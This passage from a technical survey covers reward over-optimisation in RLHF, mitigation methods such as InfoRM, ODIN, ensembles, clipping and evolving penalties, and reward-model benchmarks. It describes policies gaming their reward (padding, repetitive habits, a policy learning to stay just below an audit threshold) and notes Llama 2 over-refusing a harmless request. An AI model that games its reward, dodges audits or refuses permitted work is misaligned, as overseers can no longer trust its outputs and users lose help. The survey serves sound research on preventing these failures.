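Keeping old and general-purpose labels reduces the problem. Pooling helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, replacing half of the on-policy pairs with public ones slightly reduced the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses and made it much more accurate on the public data. A developer who plans to reuse a reward model for later policies has good reason to accept that small loss.

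### Rare but serious harms

Hu and colleagues illustrate a wasted question with a drawing of a robot learning to pick up blocks while its overseer tells it not to harm humans. They are right that this advice does not help the robot grip a block, but it becomes the most important thing the overseer could have said once a person reaches for the same block.

Rare harms are easy to miss when all comparisons come from the current policy. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains dangerous instructions. A round of 1,000 pairs includes 2,000 answers, and the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 18%. Most developers would conclude that the difference does not matter for this policy. But training can make a rare feature dominant if the reward model happens to favour it. If training raised the rate to one in 100, the next round would contain about 20 dangerous answers, and raters could correct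 the reward model.

Repeated collection can therefore catch a harm that training has made common, if the developer tests the policy before releasing it. It works less well for harms that stay rare, or that appear only after release, when users send prompts the developer never tried. More rounds also will not help if raters consistently fail to recognise the harm.

For these cases, developers can write prompts and answers that the policy would seldom produce and have people compare them. Walsh's rule supports this, because it weighs each mistake by how bad it is as well as how likely it is. A harm that occurs in one in 10,000 answers and is 10,000 times as bad as an ordinary flaw does as much damage, on average, as a flaw in every answer. Preference labels do not record severity, so the developer has to decide how many safety comparisons to include. Hu and colleagues found that exploratory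 questions lowered performance, but this is not strong evidence against including safety comparisons, because the scores in their tasks measured movement and did not cover rare disasters.

Broad safety coverage can make a policy refuse too often. If the dataset teaches the reward model to favor refusals but includes few harmless requests that sound dangerous, the policy may learn to refuse those too, as Llama 2 did with the Linux question. Safety comparisons therefore need to include such requests, with the helpful answer preferred, so that the reward model learns to tell them apart from harmful ones.

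## Leaving differences out of the reward model or discounting them

Better comparisons teach a reward model more about what people want, but it will still learn preferences that a developer wants the policy to ignore, such as raters' preference for longer responses. The developer can remove such a difference from the reward model's representation or score, or leave the model unchanged and give some of its judgments less weight while the policy trains. Most of these methods need no new human labels, so each depends on an assumption about which differences are safe to ignore.

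### Compressing the representation

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an information bottleneck to limit how much a reward model's representation can retain about a response. The aim is to keep what helps predict people's choices and discard the rest.

A language model reads the prompt and response and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry in a list of numbers $s$. Training draws each entry at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and a small network converts the list into a score. The loss on a preference pair is

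$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}} + \lambda\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(s \mid x,y_w)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(s \mid x,y_l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N})\right]$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is a penalty on stored information. $p(s \mid x,y)$ is the distribution of the list for a response, $\mathcal{N}$ is a standard normal distribution for every entry, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. An entry with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2)$ nats to the penalty, before weighting by $\lambda$. This amount is 0 if $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every response, but then the entry is pure noise. Recording a feature means moving the mean or reducing the noise, which lowers the total loss only if the prediction loss falls by more than the weighted penalty rises.

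Recording a rare feature adds little to the bottleneck's average penalty, because the penalty falls mainly on the responses that have the feature. If a shift of 4 in an entry's mean marks a factual error, the penalty is 8 nats for each response with an error, or 0.08 nats per response on average if 1% of responses have errors. Marking every response as long or short, with a shift of 2 in either direction, adds 2 nats per response, 25 times as much. In theory, then, the bottleneck works against the standard loss's tendency to learn length before rare errors. But if raters choose longer answers often enough, recording length improves the model's predictions by enough to outweigh the penalty. The loss does not distinguish a bias that raters share from something they value.

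Miao, Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and PPO. They trained proxies on the gold model's labels, once unaltered and once with 25% flipped. With a standard proxy, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising, and flipping labels made this much worse. With the compressed proxy, both rewards kept rising in both cases. A KL penalty helped the standard proxy up to a coefficient of 0.001. Larger penalties lowered the final gold reward, and the compressed proxy did better throughout.

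Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, add a way to detect over-optimisation without a gold reward. They asked GPT-4 to flag responses that were overly cautious, off-topic or repetitive. In the compressed representation, the flagged responses lay far from the starting policy's responses, while the others stayed close. The distance is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s - m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - m)}$$

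where $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's lists. A departure counts for more in a direction in which those lists hardly vary. If the lists are roughly normally distributed, about 1% of the starting policy's responses should lie beyond a known distance. A developer can track the share of new responses beyond it during training and stop when that share jumps.

The 2025 version also subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with policies trained on a standard reward model with a KL penalty. The table gives the results on harmlessness prompts, excluding ties.

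| Language model | Compression alone: wins | Losses | Compression and distance penalty: wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 28.4% | 42.8% | 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6% | 32.9% | 45.2% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7% | 37.8% | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1% | 27.3% | 42.1% | 18.8% |

Compression alone lost more often than it won for two of the four models. With the distance penalty, it won more often than it lost for all four. On helpfulness prompts, it then won 65–76% of comparisons and lost 7–11%.

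A response with a large distance is unusual but not necessarily bad. The starting policies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* already invented details in most of their answers about nonexistent things, so a detector built on such answers would treat invented details as normal. GPT-4 both flagged the faulty responses and judged the final policies, so neither step would catch a flaw that GPT-4 overlooks.

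### Separating length from quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, target length alone. Their reward model has two final layers on the same representation, one for a quality score $r_Q$ and one for a length score $r_L$. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum of the two scores. An extra loss term is

$$\left|\mathrm{corr}(r_Q, L)\right| - \mathrm{corr}(r_L, L)$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and the correlations cover all the responses in a training batch. This term is lowest when the length score rises exactly in line with length and the quality score has no correlation with it. A further term pushes the weights of the two layers towards a right angle. After training, the developer discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score.

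Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 22,065 human comparisons. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the effect within pairs was smaller (see table). The last row follows from the first two because people preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs.

| | Standard reward model | Quality score |
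|---|---|---|
| Correct when people preferred the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Correct when people preferred the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| Share of pairs in which the longer response scored higher | 78% | 73% |

The quality score still favoured the longer response more often than people did. This can happen because the batch mixes responses to different prompts. If answers to prompts that call for long answers tend to get low scores, the correlation between length and score across the batch can be 0 even though the longer of two answers to the same prompt usually scores higher. The policy responds to differences between answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts would be a better target.

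Chen and colleagues compared policies with similar average lengths because GPT-4, their main judge, tends to favour long answers. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained on the quality score still beat those trained on a standard reward model, under both PPO and a simpler algorithm, even though the standard model had been tuned more, including with a penalty for each extra token.

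They also asked eight college students to compare answers from the two kinds of policy, using 60 prompts at each of three average lengths and at least three ratings per comparison. The students preferred the policies trained on the quality score at every length, and the preference grew as length increased. This is direct human evidence that the method helps, although the group was small and the guidelines asked the students to consider brevity and directness.

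### Ignoring a feature without punishing what comes with it

A score that has no correlation with length can undervalue answers that are long for a good reason. If $q$ is true quality, removing its correlation with length leaves

$$q - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q, L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}\,L$$

Suppose answers one standard deviation longer are 0.3 points better on average because they cover more. The new score then deducts 0.3 points for each standard deviation of extra length, whether the answer is padded or informative.

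Causal reward models have a narrower aim. If $y$ and $y'$ are two versions of an answer that differ only in an irrelevant feature, the model should satisfy

$$r(x,y) = r(x,y')$$

Padding an answer from 100 words to 200 should not change its score, but an answer that uses the extra 100 words for a useful warning can still score higher. A developer can encourage the reward model to ignore padding by adding a loss term that penalises the squared difference between the scores of the original and padded answers.

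The hard part is producing the second version. A program can delete headings and bold type without changing the words, but removing flattery or a confident tone means rewriting sentences, which may also change the content. The developer also has to identify the irrelevant feature in advance. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* groups causal rewards with ODIN among methods for spurious features that developers already know about.

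The forecasting experiments by Wang and colleagues showed that training on such pairs can change a policy's behaviour. But the edits in those experiments raised or lowered the reward for a feature instead of removing its effect on the score, so the results are only indirect evidence for causal reward models.

### Limits on extreme scores

Clipping replaces every score above a limit $c$ with $c$, and every score below $-c$ with $-c$. In the earlier example, confident bluffs scored 2 and good answers 1, so strong optimisation produced mostly bluffs. If the developer clips scores at 1, both score 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the share of bluffs then falls from 99% to 0.3%, and average quality rises from −0.97 to 0.99.

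A limit of 1.5 would be too high, because bluffs would still make up a third of answers and stronger optimisation would increase that share. If the limit is too low, very good answers earn no more than fairly good ones. Chen and colleagues found in practice that a suitable limit improved their policies, but a tight one stopped the policies from learning to give better answers. They could not find a simple rule for choosing the limit.

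In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) intervene earlier, while the reward model is training. They trace the problem to responses whose internal representations differ greatly in magnitude, which can produce extreme scores. They add a loss term that pushes the sum of the scores in each batch towards 0. The Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on the overall level of the scores, so in principle the added term can set that level without making any comparison harder to fit.

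With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, this produced policies that gave 40% shorter answers on AlpacaEval 2 and had a 7% higher win rate. Hong and colleagues use "over-optimisation" to mean overfitting by the reward model. Better accuracy on new responses should help a policy, but it does not measure how fast gold reward falls as training continues.

### Discounting scores on which reward models disagree

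Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, treat disagreement between reward models as a sign that a score is unreliable. They trained five copies of a reward model on the same pairs, each with a different random initial final layer and a different order of examples. They then combined the five scores in one of three ways:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i r_i \qquad \text{uncertainty-weighted: } \bar r - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(r_i)$$

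Suppose four models score a response 1 and the fifth scores it 6. The mean is 2, the worst case is 1, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the uncertainty-weighted score is 0. A response that all five models score 1 gets 1 under every rule. The first response, which one model may have overrated, therefore ranks higher under the mean, ties under the worst case, and ranks lower under the uncertainty-weighted score.

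They measured reward with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean showed some when labels were flipped. All three rules raised gold reward over the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gold reward.

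Random flips are a favourable test for an ensemble, since each model is likely to fit them a little differently. But people often make the same mistake repeatedly, and every model trained on their labels will learn it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, and that they worked better when their models differed from the start of pretraining rather than only in their reward training. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their models shared some errors.

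### Judging reliability from one reward model

Ensembles require training and running several reward models, so researchers have looked for signs of unreliability within a single one. The reward model in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) outputs several quantiles of the reward a response might deserve. The median is the score, and the width of an interval around it measures the uncertainty. The interval is calibrated on held-out data to contain the true reward a chosen share of the time. During training, responses with wide intervals influence the policy less.

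They illustrate the need with a request for a brief, practical tip. A helpful reply scores 8, and a long reply full of buzzwords scores 20. The average over four replies is 9, so GRPO's standardised scores are −0.15 for the helpful reply and +1.66 for the long one. The unreliable score of 20 raises the average enough that training discourages the helpful reply instead of encouraging it. Pan and colleagues report that their method reduced reward hacking and improved policies on three preference datasets. However, their guarantee for the intervals assumes that new responses resemble the held-out data, and a policy's responses gradually move away from that data during training.

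*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) checks whether a small change to the reward model would reverse its verdict. A response's advantage $A_j$ is its score minus the average score of its group. Training makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The smallest change to the final layer's weights that would flip the sign is

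$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert \phi_j - \bar\phi \rVert}$$

where $\phi_j$ is the response's representation and $\bar\phi$ is the group's average. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error the developer wants to guard against.

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, and their representations lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the average, so their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first response keeps 60% of its advantage. The second's advantage is multiplied by −1, so training makes that response less likely instead of more likely. The method therefore favours conventional answers when score gaps are small. It could also weaken or reverse a correct penalty on an unusual bad answer if the reward model scored that answer only slightly below average.

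The table shows win rates against human-written answers, as judged by a gold model. The ensemble used uncertainty weighting, and its three reward models were smaller so that their total size was similar to the single model's.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | No correction | Ensemble | Sign check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
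| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The sign check helped most where uncorrected training did badly, and it did not help the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on summaries. Its advantage shrank as the reward model's training set grew. The ensemble did worse than uncorrected training on every summary task, which conflicts with Coste and colleagues' results. The smaller reward models may explain part of this, but larger ones did not help the ensemble with the smallest policy. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold win rate, which a developer working with real people's preferences could not do.

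The sign check did not replace the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.001$, gold reward collapsed with or without the check.

### Penalties that change with the policy

The methods so far fix their rule before training begins. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, add new rules as the policy finds new tricks. They call the method Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses along with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits in the responses that scored above their group's average, and writes at most one new penalty. A second check discards the penalty if an existing one already covers it. A smaller model then tests every response against the active list, and the reward becomes

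$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties the response triggers})$$

A penalty leaves the list once no sampled response triggers it. This work runs in the background, so it does not delay policy training.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient and writing short stories. They used reward models trained on psychologists' judgments and readers' preferences. The table gives scores on outside benchmarks.

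| Task | Training reward | Best score during training | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, when the policy was trained on the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising after the benchmark score had begun to fall. The policy's outputs became very repetitive. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". One habit also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

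Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling run, each matching a high-scoring response that triggered no penalties with one that triggered at least one. They retrained the model on these and the original 30,000 or so pairs. Accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new policy on the retrained model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing. The new pairs had closed some loopholes, but the policy exploited others, so the penalties discovered in that run were mostly different from the first set.

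Dynalize accepts a penalty for a habit only if the larger model notices it and it appears in responses to at least two of the 16 sampled prompts. A habit in 1% of responses would meet the second condition in about 4% of samples, and one in 0.1% of responses in about 1 in 2,000. The method therefore suits habits that become widespread, and will usually miss rare but serious faults. It also adds the work of judging every response.

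Language models scored both benchmarks, and the gain in counselling held under three judges. Four of the five researchers work at the health company Sword Health, and three of them helped create the counselling benchmark. The counselling data and reward model are private, so other teams cannot repeat that half of the study.

### How much the evidence supports these methods

| Method | Judge of the trained policies |
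|---|---|
| Compressed representation | A gold model and GPT-4 |
| Separate length score | GPT-4 and eight students |
| Scores that sum to 0 | A gold model and a benchmark with a model as judge |
| Ensembles | A gold model |
| Sign check | Gold models |
| Evolving penalties | Benchmarks with models as judges |

Of these methods, only the separate length score has support from human comparisons of the trained policies. The other gains may be real, but testing against a gold model cannot detect biases that people share, which are the ones these methods most need to remove. GPT-4 is a more independent judge than the gold model, though it has its own bias towards length and polish.

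Selection helps most when the reward model is small, the labels are few or noisy, and different reward models make different errors. It is much less certain to help when the labels themselves favour the wrong thing. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested two common repairs in such a setting, where neither proxy could check facts. Two language models from outside the policies' families compared each trained policy with its starting point. The trained policy won 66.6% of comparisons with no repair, 60.4% with a length penalty, and 61.4% when trained on the lower of two scores from reward models of different families. Each repair had only two training runs, and no people judged the answers, but both drops were several times larger than the variation between unrepaired runs.

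### The removed feature was partly valuable

The length penalty failed partly because, among that policy's answers to the same prompt, longer ones had slightly higher gold reward as well as higher proxy reward. The researchers chose the size of the penalty in 150-step trial runs to keep answers near their starting length of 224 tokens. Over 600 steps, the answers shrank to 152 tokens, whereas unrepaired training had lengthened them to 420.

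Suppose an extra paragraph is worth 0.2 points to readers, but the reward model gives it 0.5. The right correction is to subtract 0.3. Subtracting the full 0.5 undervalues the paragraph by 0.2, and the policy will cut useful paragraphs instead of adding needless ones. A developer cannot find the right correction from the original labels, because those labels produced the 0.5. Finding it takes new judgments from experts or from people who have time to read both versions carefully. The same difficulty applies to formatting and expressions of sympathy, which some readers value in some answers.

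### The policy moves to another feature

A reward model usually has more than one mistaken preference. If it gives ten unrelated features a bonus and the developer removes nine of the bonuses, strong optimisation can still make the tenth feature appear in nearly every answer. The retrained counselling model fits this pattern, since its policy adopted mostly new habits. Fixing the most visible fault can also lead the developer to overestimate progress if they then check only for that fault.

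The ensemble in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* probably failed for a related reason. Taking the lower of two reward models' scores removes the incentive for features that only one model rewards, but not for those that both reward, and the answers grew to 728 tokens. Agreement between two reward models is weak evidence of quality when neither can detect the fault.

The same second reward model was more useful for deciding which answers to check. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* also tested audits, in which the gold reward replaced the proxy reward for a few answers, with a fine if the proxy had overrated them by more than a set margin. Auditing answers that the proxy scored far above the second reward model, about 8% of the total, raised the win rate to 73.1%. Random audits of 5% of answers raised it to 70.9% and were about as effective per audit. There were also signs that the policy was learning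 to stay just below the gap that triggered a targeted audit.

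## How reward models are evaluated for use in training

The most direct way to choose between reward models is to train a policy on each and ask people which policy gives better answers. This requires a training run and many human judgments for each reward model, so developers usually start with a test that takes less work. They hold back some preference pairs from training and use the reward model to score both responses in each pair. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response people preferred scores higher.

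When raters disagree, even an ideal reward model falls well short of 100% accuracy. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) notes that annotators of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset agree only about 63% of the time. If a share $p$ of raters prefer one response, two raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is about 0.63 when $p$ is 0.75. A reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore match at most about 75% of individual labels. Held-out pairs also usually come from the same raters as the training pairs, so a reward model scores higher if it has learned those raters' preference for longer responses. Developers of public benchmarks try to avoid both problems by using mostly pairs in which one answer is clearly right.

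### RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, is the most widely used benchmark. *RightDiff* (2026) lists its four parts: 350 pairs of ordinary chat answers, 456 harder chat pairs with adversarial instructions, 1,431 safety pairs, and 740 reasoning pairs from mathematics, coding and similar tasks. Scores are now close to the maximum, with the best reward model in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reaching 95.0%. The developers of another popular reward model had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts, so some high scores may partly reflect training on the benchmark's prompts. RewardBench also favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026).

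*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%, as it would with two answers. Five of the six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth uses prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well here if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, with a wider gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Otherwise, a policy could get more reward by always answering "green" than by avoiding mistakes.

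*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model's scores depend more on content than on style. GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers, so a reward model could not succeed by recognising the stronger author. In one example, the right answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a third answer, which repeated the error and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

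RM-Bench has a right and a wrong answer for each prompt, each written in a concise version, a detailed one, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy covers comparisons where both answers have the same style, easy accuracy covers those where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy covers those where the wrong answer does.

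| Benchmark | Prompts | Score from guessing | High recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | About 3,000 | 50% | 95.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 25% on five of six parts | 85.0% |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | 50% | 92.8% |

The last two scores come from a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM*. The RewardBench 2 score belongs to a language model with 27 billion parameters that judges answers in writing, and the RM-Bench score belongs to an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters. The reward model that scored 95.0% on RewardBench scored only 76.5% on RewardBench 2 and 75.4% on RM-Bench. Precise instructions remain difficult, and the best reward model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results scored 66.3% on them, compared with 98.4% for staying on topic.

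The leading reward models of 2024 scored 46.6% on hard accuracy, below chance, because they gave higher scores to better-styled wrong answers. Scores in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) suggest that this depends heavily on the training data.

| Reward model | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, built on Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 2 trained on the same preference data | 9 billion | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
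| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3 | 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models, trained on the same data, were almost equally swayed by style. The later series used different data. Even its smallest model did better on hard comparisons, and its larger models did better still. Increasing model size therefore seems to help most when the training labels capture the distinction, though the base models also differ.

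### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked reward-model tests against human votes on policies trained with those reward models. They chose nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each one to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The original model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired the response it scored highest with one of the others, then trained the policy on these pairs by direct preference optimisation. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena along with three unmodified models, where visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model wrote which answer.

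The trained policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on the Arena's scale, where a gap of 44 points means the better policy wins about 56% of votes. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement over the starting policy, which scored 1178. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

Among the many measures they tried, accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes predicted these scores best. This measure, part of their benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations, had a correlation of 0.77 with the scores. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any area. A reward model's ability to rank 20 chatbots overall had almost no predictive value, and RewardBench results correlated negatively with the scores.

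A correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also identified the best measure after seeing the results. They warn that their findings apply to one starting policy and one training method.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, a study presented at the ACL conference, reached a more negative conclusion about existing benchmarks. They tested 14 public reward models on mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong and taste plays no part. For each of 500 problems, they drew 1,024 responses from a policy and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. They then fitted one curve to the proxy reward and another to the gold reward, which was either a strong reward model's score or simply whether the answer was correct.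 Their measure of over-optimisation is

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(d) - g(d)|\, \mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^k f(d)\, \mathrm{d}d}$$

Here $f$ is the gold curve, $g$ the proxy curve, $d$ the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ the furthest point reached. If the proxy curve were always twice as high as the gold curve, $\gamma$ would be 1. Unlike the capture index, which compares gains at one point in training, $\gamma$ covers the whole curve.

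Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 model evaluations per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that would predict it with less computation. They tried 16 ways of choosing right and wrong answers. The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ four of them explained ($r^2$), with correctness as the gold reward.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | MetaMATH-Mistral 7B policy | Llama 3 8B policy |
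|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF (RewardBench's method) | 3% | 1% |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles (RM-Bench's method) | 41% | 32% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% | 60% |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 94% | 84% |

They draw three rules for benchmarks from this. First, right and wrong answers should differ as little as possible except in correctness. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, human solutions averaged 219 tokens and model-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by length. Second, a benchmark should compare several right and wrong answers per prompt. Third, those answers should come from many different models, because restyling one answer adds little variety.

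They also warn that Goodhart's law can apply to benchmarks. One benchmark explained about 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ but 74% of the variation in policies trained with PPO, while another explained 83% of the variation in those policies. With only 14 reward models, the difference between the two benchmarks could be due to chance.

In an extension to code and safety with nine reward models, their method again predicted best-of-16 results better than existing benchmarks did. RM-Bench's safety scores had a strong negative correlation with how the selected responses behaved, but GPT-4o-mini judged the safety results, and Kim and colleagues found its judgments unstable. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that RMB's developers also found ordinary pairwise accuracy, the usual benchmark measure, to be only weakly related to the quality of the aligned model. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report a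 strong correlation between RM-Bench scores and the performance of policies trained with PPO.

Most of the disagreement is about which pairs to test on. The last two designs in the table also measure accuracy, and they predicted over-optimisation well. Frick and colleagues' most predictive pairs resemble theirs in one respect, since they contain natural answers from 20 strong chatbots. RewardBench's pairs did badly in both studies. Accuracy on realistic pairs therefore seems useful, while accuracy on pairs whose answers obviously come from different sources may be nearly worthless.

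The results also depend on the choice of outcome to predict. Frick and colleagues used Arena votes to predict other Arena votes, so a reward model that shares the voters' preference for length and formatting would do well on both. When they adjusted the policies' scores for style, the scores' correlation with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while their correlation with tests of correctness did not change. Kim and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, which is a better guide to truthfulness but leaves out the other things people want from an answer.

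Accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) found a rank correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the gain from best-of-n, against 0.61 for PPO. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models with a wide range of scores. They then trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good ones. Accuracy is therefore more useful for rejecting poor reward models than for choosing among good ones, which may be why studies restricted to leading models often find weak correlations.

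Malik and colleagues also found that some reward models with high scores gave poor results because they did not suit the policy. Performance fell sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, or when their training prompts came from different sources. They recommend copying the recipe of a successful reward model instead of using the model itself. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found that sharing a model family mattered little, but it measured the gap between proxy and gold reward, whereas Malik and colleagues measured performance on nine tasks. Frick and colleagues' reward models came from several families, yet accuracy still predicted the results. Their method used each reward model only to select pairs from the starting policy's responses, so a mismatch could do less harm.

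### Why equal accuracy can lead to different results

If a reward model's errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, accuracy determines how much of any proxy score is real. Wen and colleagues express this relationship with an integral, which simplifies to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

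where $a$ is accuracy on random pairs of responses to the same prompt. On average, 21% of a proxy score is gold reward at 65% accuracy, 50% at 75%, and 79% at 85%. Under these assumptions, two reward models with equal accuracy are equally good.

Wen and colleagues tested this prediction on ten reward models, all built on Llama 3 8B and trained on the same pairs with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 combinations. Some were well outside the predicted relationship. One gold model's reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger, while another's fell under nearly every proxy. Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but over-optimisation also depends on whether its errors favour responses that a policy can learn to produce.

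### The gold-model experiment as a test

Researchers can use gold-model experiments to answer some questions that they cannot answer in experiments with people. They can choose the number of labels and the share that are wrong, then repeat the experiment with only one of these changed. Because the gold model supplies the labels, any loss of gold reward must come from the proxy or the training, not from rater mistakes. Coste and colleagues explain that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies, to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

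This design can give misleading results when the gold model and the proxy make the same mistake. Suppose an extra paragraph is worth nothing to readers, but the gold model gives it 0.3 points and the proxy gives it 0.5. If a policy adds two paragraphs, the experiment records a real gain of 0.6 and rent of 0.4. Readers actually gained nothing, so the full 1-point increase in the proxy's score is rent. A repair that removed only the 0.2-point difference per paragraph would appear to solve the problem completely.

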